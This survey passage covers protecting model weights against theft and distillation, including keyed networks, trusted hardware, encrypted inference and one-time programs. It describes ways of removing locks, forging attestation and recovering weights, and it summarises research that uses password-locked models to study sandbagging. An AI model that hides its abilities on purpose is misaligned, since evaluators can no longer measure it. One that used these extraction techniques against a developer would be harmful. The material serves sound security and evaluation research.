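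Language models are already large, and people share them anyway. At 100 megabits a second, a 14-gigabyte model takes about 19 minutes to send. Making the file ten times larger would raise this to just over three hours, which would be unlikely to stop a thief. Every paying customer would face the same wait, and Alpirez Bock and colleagues cite this burden on legitimate distribution as one reason incompressibility does not suit mobile apps.

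Distillation also avoids the incompressibility guarantee. That guarantee concerns smaller programs that do the same job as the original, and a decryption program must do its job exactly, since a few wrong bits can ruin the message. A student model only has to be about as good as its teacher and can be much smaller, so a distiller can get a compact substitute without compressing the protected file.

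To make leaks traceable, the developer gives each customer a program with a different watermark, and can then trace a copy found online to the customer who received it. *The Blob* explains that this depends on incompressibility, because an attacker who can compress the program will probably destroy the watermark in the process.

If 200 hospitals each received a differently marked model, the developer could tell which hospital's copy had appeared on a file-sharing site. That might discourage staff from leaking the model, but the mark would not prove that they had leaked it, because an intruder could have stolen the file. A student model trained on the original model's answers has new weights, so it does not inherit a mark that exists only in the original file. To trace student models, the developer would need a mark in the answers.

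Device binding limits where a program can run. In the design Alpirez Bock and colleagues describe, the device contains a secret hardware key. Before encrypting a message, the program computes a query from it and sends the query to the device. The device uses its key to compute a response, and the program continues only if the response is correct. Because the query depends on the message, a copied program can use an intercepted response only for that message.

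Device binding closely resembles the permission tokens that Cheng and colleagues propose, with the device taking the owner's place. It has the same weakness if the user can remove the check from the program. Alpirez Bock and colleagues cite a proof that secure device binding is possible, but the proof assumes both indistinguishability obfuscation and a secure hardware component. They also construct an artificial encryption scheme whose key anyone can extract from any ordinary white-box version, though the same scheme can be secure when tied to a device.

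Binding a released model to a device would make a copied file useless on another machine. It would also limit a keyholder to the speed of the approved device. If that device were a laptop producing 20 tokens a second, generating 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take just under three days, compared with 83 minutes on the server in the earlier example. The delay might be a problem for a distiller in a hurry, but many would leave the laptop running until it finished.

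Alpirez Bock and colleagues developed device binding mainly for mobile payments, where the attacker is usually malware and the phone's owner is the victim. When a keyholder distills a model, the attacker owns the device, and the device responds to every query as designed.

They also considered tying a cipher to an application that first asks for a password or checks each input, but decided not to define this formally, partly because an attacker who controls the machine could intercept a valid password and use it with a copied program. Tying a model to a filter that rejects suspicious questions would raise the same difficulty, and the filter would also have to distinguish a distiller's question from a doctor's.

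Even if the hospital's diagnostic model met all these goals perfectly, the software team could still distil it on the approved server with the hospital's own key. The student model would then run on any suitable computer without a key. The team would have no reason to copy the original file, so its size and watermark would not matter.

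## Neural networks trained or altered to need a key

Encrypted weights become readable in memory once the program decrypts them. Some researchers have therefore tried to make the network itself depend on a key, so that copied weights give bad answers without it.

### Training on scrambled pictures

A developer can build a key into a network during training. MaungMaung and Kiya (*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, 2021) divided each training picture into small square blocks and changed the pixels in every block using a secret key. In one version, the key is a random list of bits, one for each colour value in a block. Wherever the bit is 1, the program inverts the value, so that 200 on a scale of 0 to 255 becomes 55. The network learns only from pictures changed this way, so a keyholder must change each new picture with the same key before submitting it. Someone without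 the key can still run the network, but most of its answers are wrong.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the network got 93.41% of pictures right with the correct key and an average of 12.67% with wrong keys. Guessing would get 10%, and an unprotected network got 95.45%. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 categories, the network got 72.63% with the correct key and 0.68% with wrong keys, compared with 73.70% for an unprotected network.

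A longer key did not make the protection stronger. Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels with three colours need a 48-bit key, and blocks of 16 by 16 need a 768-bit key. With the 768-bit key, the CIFAR-10 network still classified 88.27% of images correctly when the researchers supplied wrong keys.

An attacker may not need the exact key either. Changing one of the 48 bits lowered accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, so an attacker can use accuracy to tell whether guesses are getting closer. That doesn't work against a cipher such as AES, where a key with one wrong bit produces nonsense. MaungMaung and Kiya searched for the key this way and reached only 37.44% accuracy, but the same search reached 80.97% against another version of the scheme, which encrypts some pixel values.

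Attackers can also retrain the network. An attacker who fine-tuned the locked network to work with a new key, using 10,000 labelled pictures (a fifth of the training set), reached 87.06% accuracy. The stolen weights may not have contributed much to this, because the student models in Shafran and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, reached accuracy in the same range without access to the original weights.

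### Altering a finished network

Other methods lock a network after training. *Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) encrypts every weight with keys derived from one master key, and the network works correctly only for someone who has the master key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes AdaLoc, which uses a network's most influential weights as the key. Without them, accuracy falls to little better than guessing. The owner can later update the model by changing only those weights. AdaLoc stores them in secure hardware. NNSplitter, a related scheme, deliberately damages some weights and stores the information needed to repair them in such hardware.

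In *LoREnc* (2026), which mainly covers the image generator Stable Diffusion, the key restores a customised version of the model without revealing the original weights. *SECNEURON* (2025) encrypts a language model's neurons individually and decrypts only those that an authorised task needs. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) scrambles the numbers inside a language model as it runs, and a user without the key gets only a token that marks the answer as blocked.

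Altered weights can have the same weakness as scrambled pictures, which is that a partly correct key gives partly correct answers. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) exploits this in a network whose weights are rearranged using a key derived from tiny manufacturing differences in a chip. The attack recovered most of the key and nearly all of the original accuracy within minutes. The work required grew only in proportion to the key's length, whereas with a good cipher each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key.

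### How KeyObf splits a secret number

KeyObf, the keyed scheme from *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, divides a correction between the released file and the key. Suppose the owner multiplies one layer's weights and biases by 0.25. The layer's output is then a quarter of what it should be, and a later step has to multiply it by 4. KeyObf stores only part of that correction in the file. If the key contains the number 20, the file contains 0.2, and a keyholder's machine multiplies the two to get 4. In general, for a layer scaled by α,

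1/α = r_file × r_key.

Without r_key, the signal in this example is 20 times too weak. In the tests, the designers chose α at random between 0.1 and 0.4 and r_key between 10 and 50. They applied corrections at ten places in each network, with a separate r_key for each output of the layer, which gave one of the networks 352 secret numbers.

KeyObf gives every user the same protected model, along with a personal key and a credential, which is a small file containing the encrypted secret numbers. The software checks the credential, decrypts the numbers and runs the model. KeyObf also moves the weights into compiled code, gives the network's operations meaningless names and adds fake layers to confuse anyone who inspects the file.

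Every user's credential contains the same secret numbers, so a user who read them out of memory could unlock the model for anyone with a copy. The designers assume authorised users will not share their keys and leave better protection of the numbers on the user's machine to future work.

Six image classifiers (VGG11, MobileNetV2 and four sizes of ResNet) averaged 71.39% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 categories, before protection and 71.38% afterwards with the correct key. Protection increased their average running time by 88%, from 208.65 to 391.31 milliseconds.

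### Refusing to run and being unable to run

KeyObf's software does not start the model if a user supplies a wrong key or no credential, so there is no accuracy to measure in those cases. Someone who controls the machine may be able to delete this check, as with Cheng and colleagues' wrapper, so the designers also bypassed it to test whether the network still worked. They compared the full scheme with two earlier tools that have no key and with a "check-only" version, which requires a credential but stores the complete correction in the file.

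| Version | Without a credential | With the check bypassed | Share of weights extracted | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Works | No check | 100% | 208.65 ms |
| ModelObfuscator | Works | No check | 97.76% | 335.00 ms |
| DynaMO | Works | No check | 51.60% | 388.00 ms |
| KeyObf, check only | Refuses | Works | 48.90% | 390.01 ms |
| KeyObf, full | Refuses | Invalid output | 48.90% | 391.31 ms |

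The secret numbers account for the difference between the last two rows and add only 1.3 milliseconds. They do not hide the weights, and a tool could extract about half of the weights by monitoring the program as it runs.

The designers give no accuracy figure for the invalid output, but another test suggests that it is close to guessing. They gave a simulated attacker 100 labelled pictures and 2,000 attempts to find the secret numbers for ResNet56. With 352 numbers, accuracy averaged 1.9% over three trials, where guessing would give 1%. With only ten numbers, one for each place in the network, all three trials succeeded and accuracy averaged 68.2%, compared with 72.61% for the original network. The attacker did not have to find the ten numbers exactly, because the network kept at least 90% of its accuracy when all of them were up to about 3% too high or 5% too low.

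*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) presents a protected inference library, which hides the model inside the software that runs it. The paper introduced several of the obfuscation methods that KeyObf uses. The tool has no key, so anyone with a copy gets correct answers. Each of five extraction methods worked on at least eight of the ten test models before protection, but all five failed on every model afterwards.

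Zhou and colleagues measured about 1% extra running time and 20% extra memory. The KeyObf paper reports about 61% extra running time for the same tool. The two studies used different models and computers, so a developer would need to measure the overhead on its own model.

Zhou and colleagues state that ModelObfuscator cannot stop attacks that only query the model. The KeyObf paper lists copying a model from its answers among the attacks its scheme defeats, on the grounds that the attacker receives invalid answers. But only users without the key receive invalid answers. A keyholder receives answers as accurate as the original model's and can train a student on them.

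### Passwords for language models

A language model can also take a key as part of its prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They wanted to know whether safety evaluators could find an ability that a model does not normally show, so they needed models with abilities they had hidden themselves. They did not build these models to protect anything.

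Fine-tuning usually restored the ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good example often restored most of it, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on one locked ability could also restore others, even those behind different passwords. Fine-tuning was less reliable when good examples were unavailable.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used password-locked models to study sandbagging, or hiding one's true ability during a test. One team prepared the models and another tried to identify which were underperforming. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in every locked model, but examples from other tasks did not. Taylor and colleagues caution that password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises in other ways.

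Researchers have built locks that are harder to remove. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues made a model that hid its programming ability. Fine-tuning restored the ability, but clever prompts did not. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports that changing a single layer undid most of the locks tested, but not one that affected many layers.

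To control access with a password, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, trained Llama models to answer medical questions only when a secret key of ten random tokens came first. Their Llama 3 model scored 92.5 out of 100 on these questions with the key and refused to answer without it. The model itself learned to refuse, so there is no separate check to delete, but the medical knowledge remains in the weights.

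Liu and colleagues tried 30 wrong keys, and none worked. But guessing is a poor test because there are far too many possible keys to try. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that an attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model and doesn't need the key.

El Feghali and colleagues put the key into the arrangement of the weights instead. Their key swaps about 5% of the weights between layers. They train the model to work as an ordinary language model in its public arrangement and to have extra abilities in the secret one. In a model with 180 million weights, the secret arrangement recalled all 400 invented biographies from its training, and the public one recalled none. A 650-million-weight version learned Spanish in the same way. The researchers report that the lock resists attempts to extract the hidden abilities by fine-tuning.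 A user without the key therefore gets a useful but limited model, which may suit a developer better than a file that only produces nonsense.

Software outside the main model can also control access. In *Locket* (2025), this software checks a customer's permissions and attaches extra weights that make the model refuse certain requests. This suits a hosted model, because a user who had a copy of the main model could run it without the extra weights.

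A developer that wants to withhold only one ability can leave it out of the released file. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models that store specialised knowledge, such as virology, mostly in separate modules. After they removed a module, fine-tuning restored the ability about as slowly as in a model that had never seen the relevant data. They used about half a million tokens for this test and expect an attacker with much more data could recover part of the ability. A developer could release the main model to everyone and the module only to approved users, though those users could still distil what they received.

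### Attackers who do not want the key

Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP*, argued that researchers had tested locked neural networks built into computer chips against the wrong attacker. Engineers had long protected chip designs with secret keys and tested these locks against thieves who wanted to find the key. But someone who wants to copy a neural network can get a working, unlocked chip, submit inputs and train a student network on the answers. Grailoo and colleagues pointed out that the designers of an earlier lock, which relied on a special key-dependent training method and tamper-proof memory, had not considered this attacker.

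They also tested whether locking part of a network would hinder distillation. Their lock hid the sign of each weight in one layer from attackers without the key. The attacker's accuracy still rose with the number of answers, although some layers mattered more than others. Locking enough weights to stop distillation would have made the chip too expensive, and they found no acceptable compromise.

Grailoo and colleagues' remedy makes an image classifier's answers less informative and uses no key. It cuts off the less significant bits of the classifier's score for each category before the chip turns the scores into probabilities. This distorts the probabilities but usually leaves the top category unchanged. They tested five networks on pictures of handwritten digits, clothes and house numbers, and assumed that the copier had answers for the entire dataset. The copier's accuracy fell by at least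 15% on every dataset, and by at least 40% for one of the house-number networks. At the harshest setting, the accuracy of the owner's network fell by between 1% and 7%. The change did not slow the chip down or make it larger.

A student can still learn without accurate probabilities. Grailoo and colleagues also tried giving out only the top category's probability, and students trained on these answers were more accurate than those trained under the other defences. Since cutting the scores rarely changes the top category, a copier who ignored everything else would probably avoid most of the damage. Language models usually give users only text, so antidistillation for them has to change the text.

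### Tested and proved protection

Cryptographers usually prove a scheme secure by reduction: they show that anyone who breaks it could solve a problem that experts believe is hard. For example, an attacker who wins the OML forgery game described earlier must have forged a digital signature. The evidence that locked networks are secure is mostly experimental and includes no comparable reduction for the network itself.

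Adding a standard cipher does not fill this gap. KeyObf encrypts its credentials with AES, which nobody knows a practical way to break. But the simulated attacker recovered the ten secret numbers without breaking AES, by searching for numbers that made the network accurate.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* includes a theorem that removing AdaLoc's key weights makes a network unusable, which is a weaker property than making it impossible to repair. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) similarly says that when a language model's accuracy is no better than guessing, this is evidence of how the model behaves but not of what an attacker could still recover from it.

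Experiments also cover only the attacks that researchers thought to try. ModelObfuscator defeated all five extraction methods tested in 2023, but a different tool extracted nearly all its weights in KeyObf's comparison three years later. KeyObf's search test allowed 2,000 attempts in each of three trials, whereas a thief with a copy of the file could keep searching for weeks. A reduction would cover every efficient attack within its definition, including those nobody has invented yet.

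Most of these tests used small image classifiers. KeyObf's designers ran their search on ResNet56, which has fewer than a million weights, while even a fairly small language model has several billion. The results may not carry over to large language models, which can relearn a task from very little data. MaungMaung and Kiya's attacker reached only 37% accuracy after fine-tuning on 500 pictures, while a single example often restored most of a password-locked language model's ability. The locks were different, so this comparison is only rough evidence.

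## Keeping part of the computation away from the user

Locked networks are vulnerable partly because the attacker has the whole file and can keep testing changes to it. A developer can remove that advantage by keeping some of the computation or secrets where the user cannot inspect them, such as in a sealed area of the user's processor or on a server the developer controls.

### How secure hardware runs a model

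Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are trusted execution environments (TEEs) built into server processors. Each protects a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a physical one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the physical machine's operator never receives. Nvidia has added similar protection to its data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most of a language model's arithmetic. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU's protection needs a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

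If the developer of the diagnostic model used this arrangement at the hospital, it would work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the hospital, along with the software that runs the model.
2. The hospital's server starts the software in a protected virtual machine. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
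3. The developer's server checks the signatures and compares the measurement with that of the approved software. This check is called remote attestation. If everything matches, the developer's server sends the key for the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts answering questions.

If the hospital's team altered the software to save the decrypted weights to disk, the measurement would change and the developer would withhold the key. The developer still has to trust the chip makers and be sure that its own software has no flaw that would leak the weights.

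### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of the same models with and without protection on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. A well-configured language model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Standard software not tuned for protection lost 30% to 40%.

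Most of the slowdown comes from communication. Sending one instruction to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. A test program that sent about 181 separate instructions per step ran 2.41 times slower under protection. When the researchers sent the instructions to the GPU in one bundle, the program ran only 1.04 times slower.

Measurements on the older H100 vary more. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that Mistral-7B's output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second, or 15%, and a larger Qwen model's output fell by about 17%. (The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed.) They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of only 4% to 8% on the same type of GPU, and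 the loss shrank as inputs and batches grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200.

These slowdowns are small enough for commercial use, but they would not hinder a distiller. With a 3% loss of speed, the hospital's software team would need about 86 minutes instead of 83 to collect its 10,000 answers.

### Attacks on the hardware

Companies mostly use TEEs in the cloud, to protect a customer's data from the firm that runs the servers. With a released model, the TEE would have to protect the developer's model from the customer, who has the machine in its own building and can open it.

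Several recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. One of them, Battering RAM, worked on the older DDR4 type of memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it let attackers read protected data on Intel machines and insert backdoors into protected virtual machines on AMD machines. Intel, AMD and Arm replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

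*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended such attacks to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for less than $1,000. They exploited the processor's deterministic encryption, in which the same data can produce the same encrypted text again. They extracted a key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date security, which let them sign false attestation reports for software running without protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer.

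Chuang and colleagues say that Intel cannot repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, Intel states that their work does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, that drops some writes to memory. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because the encryption keeps data secret but does not check that it is current. On Intel TDX, the researchers read another virtual machine's private memory. They also gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, so that it passed attestation. An optional TDX setting prevents the memory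 reads but not the forged measurement. The researchers told Intel and AMD about the attack before publication.

According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), a DDRop attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine. A cloud customer would have to worry about a rogue technician, but a hospital that owns its server already has the control and access the attack requires.

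Some attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that lets the machine's operator read protected memory or forge attestation reports. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the connection that follows attestation. A client can check a genuine machine and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. When a developer releases a key for weights, the developer's server is the client, so it might send the key to a compromised machine.

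Forged attestation is especially damaging for a released model. The developer's server would send the key to an unprotected machine, the customer would have readable weights, and no later update could undo this. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have started to check a machine's location, or to accept only listed processors in secure buildings. A model developer could do the same, but the hospital would have to rent a server in an approved data centre instead of using its own.

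### Splitting a model between secure and ordinary hardware

Phones and many other devices have trusted execution environments (TEEs) that are too small and slow for a whole model. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) cites a limit of about 10 megabytes of secure memory for trusted applications, so it keeps only the repair information there and leaves the damaged network in ordinary memory.

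NNSplitter can ruin a model by altering very few of its weights. In ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.17 million weights, altering 275 of them reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.07% to 10%, the same as guessing. Altering 275 weights chosen at random only reduced it to 91.35%, so NNSplitter searches for influential weights. It also spreads the changes across the layers and keeps the new values within the normal range, so that they don't stand out.

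The TEE has to store the position of each altered weight but only one value for all of them, because NNSplitter alters only weights whose original values were almost equal. In ResNet-18, all 275 original values were within 0.00008 of −0.0012. Using −0.0012 for all of them restores the full 93.07% accuracy, so the TEE stores 276 numbers instead of 550. When the model runs, the ordinary processor does most of the computation with the damaged weights, and the TEE corrects the outputs they affect.

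The designers also tested whether an attacker could repair a stolen network by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning on 10% of the training data raised a damaged VGG-11 network's accuracy from 10.78% to 48.75%, compared with 92.39% for the original.

Split language models usually disguise whole tables of weights, called matrices, instead of a few hundred values. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why a good disguise is expensive. Suppose the device has to multiply an input X by a secret matrix W. The TEE could add a random matrix R to W, let the unprotected GPU multiply X by the sum, and then subtract XR:

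X(W + R) − XR = XW.

This hides W well. But the TEE has to compute XR itself, which takes as much work as computing XW, so it gains nothing from using the GPU. Practical schemes use disguises that take less computation to remove. For example, the TEE can shuffle the columns of W or multiply each one by a secret number.

Disguises that take little compute leave traces of the original weights. For example, multiplying the column (1, 2) by 4 gives (4, 8), which is longer but points in the same direction. If the owner made the model by fine-tuning a public one, the columns of the two models still point in similar directions, and an attacker can use the public model to help undo the disguise.

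Zhou, Li and colleagues used this weakness to attack five published schemes, including NNSplitter's way of altering weights, and a combination of the disguises. They tested language and image models with up to 1.5 billion weights. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the public model on the small amount of data an attacker might have. Copies recovered from the disguised weights were on average 1.45 times as accurate as this baseline. An attacker with the undisguised weights would have reached 1.46 times, so the disguises gave almost no protection. NNSplitter's own test had shown better results partly because the attacker in it had no public version of the network to start from.

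The researchers then designed a stronger disguise that mixes columns and rows together. On average, it reduced the copies' accuracy to the baseline. But they tested it only against their existing attack, and they do not claim it would withstand one designed for it. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes another attack that breaks ArrowCloak, the strongest of the five earlier schemes.

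Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, found a flaw in some schemes that also hide the data passing through the model by adding random noise. An attacker can exploit it without a public model. To save time, the TEE prepares a small set of noise patterns when it starts and mixes them to make the noise for each input. The mixtures look random, but because they all combine the same few patterns, an attacker who records enough of them can work out the secrets. The researchers recovered one layer's secrets from LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, and report that the attack also works at the scale of a model with 405 billion weights. Their attack assumes that the TEE itself is perfectly secure.

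The failures of split models therefore add to any weakness in the hardware. Developers who can require a recent data-centre GPU can avoid these failures by protecting the whole model.

### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can hide the weights from the user and the prompt from the provider without relying on a chip maker. With homomorphic encryption, the user usually encrypts a prompt and sends it to the provider. The provider runs the model on the encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted answer, which only the user can decrypt.

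The weights stay on the provider's server, and the user receives the answer without the provider learning it or the prompt. This is a hosted model with more privacy for the user, who can still train a student on the answers. The provider can count requests but cannot read them to look for signs of distillation.

Multiparty computation divides the secrets among several computers instead. For example, to hide a weight of 7, one computer could hold 61 and another 46. These add up to 107, which becomes 07 if the computers keep only the last two digits of every sum. Each computer learns nothing about the weight from its own number, because the other could hold any value. The computers can run the whole model on such pieces by exchanging messages, then give the user the pieces of the answer. The secrets are safe as long as the computers do not pool their pieces.

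According to *HE-Guardrail* (2026), designers of homomorphic systems commonly assume that the server runs the protocol correctly but tries to learn the user's input. Some frameworks that also aim to protect the owner's model make the same assumption about the user, but a user who wants to steal the model may not follow the protocol.

In *SEEK*, Chen and Fan (2022) studied systems that combine homomorphic encryption with multiparty computation and rely on users to follow the rules. A user who broke the rules could learn more about the weights than by querying an unencrypted service. Their attack on ResNet-18 needed fewer than 50 queries per weight on average, with an average error below 0.03%. At 50 queries per weight, recovering all of its roughly 11 million weights would take about 550 million queries, so a limit on queries would still help.

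Encrypted inference is also far too slow for most uses. Each calculation adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers, which the server must periodically remove with a slow step called bootstrapping. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, reduced the number of these steps per generated token from 11,751 to 1,072 by storing earlier results. With all their improvements, GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, takes 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and then 544 seconds per token on one H100. A 500-token answer would take more than three days, even if the time per token stayed constant as the text grew.

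Some researchers are working with larger or more specialised models. *Cachemir* (2026) evaluates a homomorphic method on models up to Llama-3-8B. *CipherGenome* (2026) processes 1,024 tokens of genetic data in 6.85 seconds, but leaves some of the calculation to the user's machine. Multiparty computation has been faster for language models. *FESC* (2026) cites an earlier system called PUMA, which, according to the title of its paper, runs secure inference of LLaMA-7B in five minutes, the time it takes to produce one token.

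An owner could also reverse the usual arrangement by encrypting the weights and giving them to the user. The user's machine would then produce encrypted answers that only the owner could decrypt, so the owner could count them. But a dishonest user could get a weight decrypted by submitting it as an answer, so the owner would need proof of what it was decrypting. Most steps would also multiply two encrypted numbers, which is slower than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

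### Programs that run only once

All these methods still give the user answers. Capping the number of answers can limit distillation if the cap is low enough for the model, as the sample-size result showed, but the owner needs a way to enforce the cap on the user's machine.

In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced one-time programs, which set the strictest cap on use. Each program gives its answer for a single input of the user's choice and then becomes useless.

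Software alone cannot limit how many times a user runs a program. The user can copy the program before running it, then run each copy on a different input. If the program deletes itself or records that it has run, the user can restore the earlier version from a backup. Obfuscation does not prevent this kind of copying, known as code lifting.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore added a simple piece of hardware called a one-time memory. It holds two secrets, reveals the one the user asks for, and destroys the other. The developer scrambles the program into a garbled circuit, which computes an answer only when the user supplies a secret label for every bit of the input. Each bit has one label for 0 and one for 1, and the developer stores each pair in its own one-time memory. A user who wants the answer for input 101 takes the labels for 1, 0 and 1. The hardware destroys the other three labels,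 so even a user with many copies of the circuit cannot run it on another input.

This would require an enormous amount of hardware and storage for a language model. A 1,000-token prompt contains 17,000 bits, and each bit would need its own one-time memory. At a trillion logic gates per token and 32 bytes per scrambled gate, the circuit for one token would take up 32 terabytes. The developer would have to supply a new circuit for every run.

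### Counters and permission tokens

A TEE can limit the number of runs with much less overhead. The software inside it reduces a counter by one before each answer and stops at zero. The user must not be able to reset the counter by restarting the machine or restoring old files, so the TEE needs either a hardware counter that only moves forward or regular contact with the developer's server. DDRop suggests that ordinary encrypted memory is not a safe place for the counter, because the processor can read old data as if it were current.

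In the scheme Cheng and colleagues propose, the owner counts permission tokens as it issues them, so the user's machine does not need a counter. Each token works for only one input, so copying or restarting the program does not let the user run a second input with the same token.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the user could run it thousands of times with one token to get thousands of different answers to the same question. To prevent this, the developer could make the token determine the random choices too, so that using it again would only repeat the same answer. A single prompt can also contain 50 questions, so the developer would have to limit the length of prompts and answers as well as their number.

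Tokens also can't limit use if the user can remove the check. Running the check and the model together in a TEE would make the check harder to remove, but would bring back the risks of the hardware.

### Quantum programs that nobody can copy

Quantum physics could in principle prevent copying, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. In 2009, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed quantum copy-protection, in which the buyer receives a program stored in a quantum state and can run it on as many inputs as they like, but cannot turn it into two working programs.

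This cannot work for a learnable function. The buyer can run the program, learn the function from its answers, and write it as ordinary software, which anyone can copy. Three answers would be enough to learn the lender's scoring formula from the earlier example. The ban on copying quantum states does not prevent this, because the answers are ordinary data. Someone distilling a language model would need only an approximate copy.

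Aaronson showed that every function that is hard to learn could be copy-protected if all parties had access to a special quantum black box, a theoretical tool that nobody can build. He left open whether this was possible without the black box. Ananth and La Placa then proved in *Secure Software Leasing* (2021) that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, it is not possible for every such function. They constructed functions that nobody can learn efficiently from their outputs, even with a quantum computer, but that anyone can recover from a working program, even a quantum one. Barak and colleagues had used a similar idea against obfuscation.

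Their proof also rules out software leasing for these functions, a weaker goal in which the user eventually returns the program and the owner checks that the user can no longer run it. However, Ananth and La Placa found a way to lease some simple functions, including versions of password checks. So, as with obfuscation, the impossibility result does not show whether a particular useful program can be protected.

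Even perfect copy-protection would not limit the number of runs. Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila proved in 2013 that quantum states cannot replace the hardware in one-time programs. If a program always gives the same output for a given input, reading that output hardly disturbs the quantum state, so the user can reverse the computation and run the program on another input. This reasoning does not apply in the same way to programs with random outputs, such as most language models. But running a language model as a quantum program would require a far larger quantum computer than anyone has built.

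### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in what they hide, whom the owner has to trust, and whether they can limit the number of answers.

| Method | What it hides | Whom or what the owner trusts | Can it cap queries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in a TEE | The weights, from the machine's operator | The chip makers and whoever can open the machine | Yes, with a counter that the user cannot reset |
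| Split model | A small secret in the TEE, and the other weights behind a disguise | The device's TEE and the strength of the disguise | Only until an attacker recovers the weights |
| Homomorphic encryption on the provider's server | The prompt and answer from the provider, and the weights from the user | In some designs, the user to follow the protocol | Yes, because the provider handles every request |
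| Multiparty computation | The weights and prompts, from each computer | The computers not to pool their secrets | Yes, if the owner runs one of the computers |
| One-time program | Everything except one answer | The maker of the one-time memories | Yes, at one input per program |
| Per-input tokens | Nothing by themselves | Whatever stops the user from removing the check | Yes, by limiting the tokens issued |
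| Quantum copy-protection | Nothing necessarily, but it prevents copying | Quantum physics and unproven assumptions | No |

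## Changing or withholding outputs so that they teach less

With keys, secure hardware or counters, an authorised user still gets some answers and can train a student model on them. A provider can also try to make those answers less useful for training. It can withhold the parts a student would learn most from, or alter the text in ways that harm the student more than they bother a reader. Researchers call the second approach antidistillation, and have developed both mainly for hosted models.

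### Why reasoning traces teach more than answers

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a teacher model's solution to a school problem about how far a man drives in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. A student model trained only on the answer, 999,000 miles, would have to get from the question to the number in one step. The teacher's reasoning trace includes the steps in between: a year has three four-month periods, 37,000 × 3 is 111,000, and 111,000 × 9 is 999,000. Each step is easy to predict from the text before it, and the same steps work for other problems.

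The trace also gives the student more text to learn from. The distillation loss has one term per token, so a 500-token trace contributes a hundred times as many terms as a five-token answer.

Distillers seek out a model's reasoning as well as its answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Anthropic's model Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

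### Hiding and summarising the reasoning

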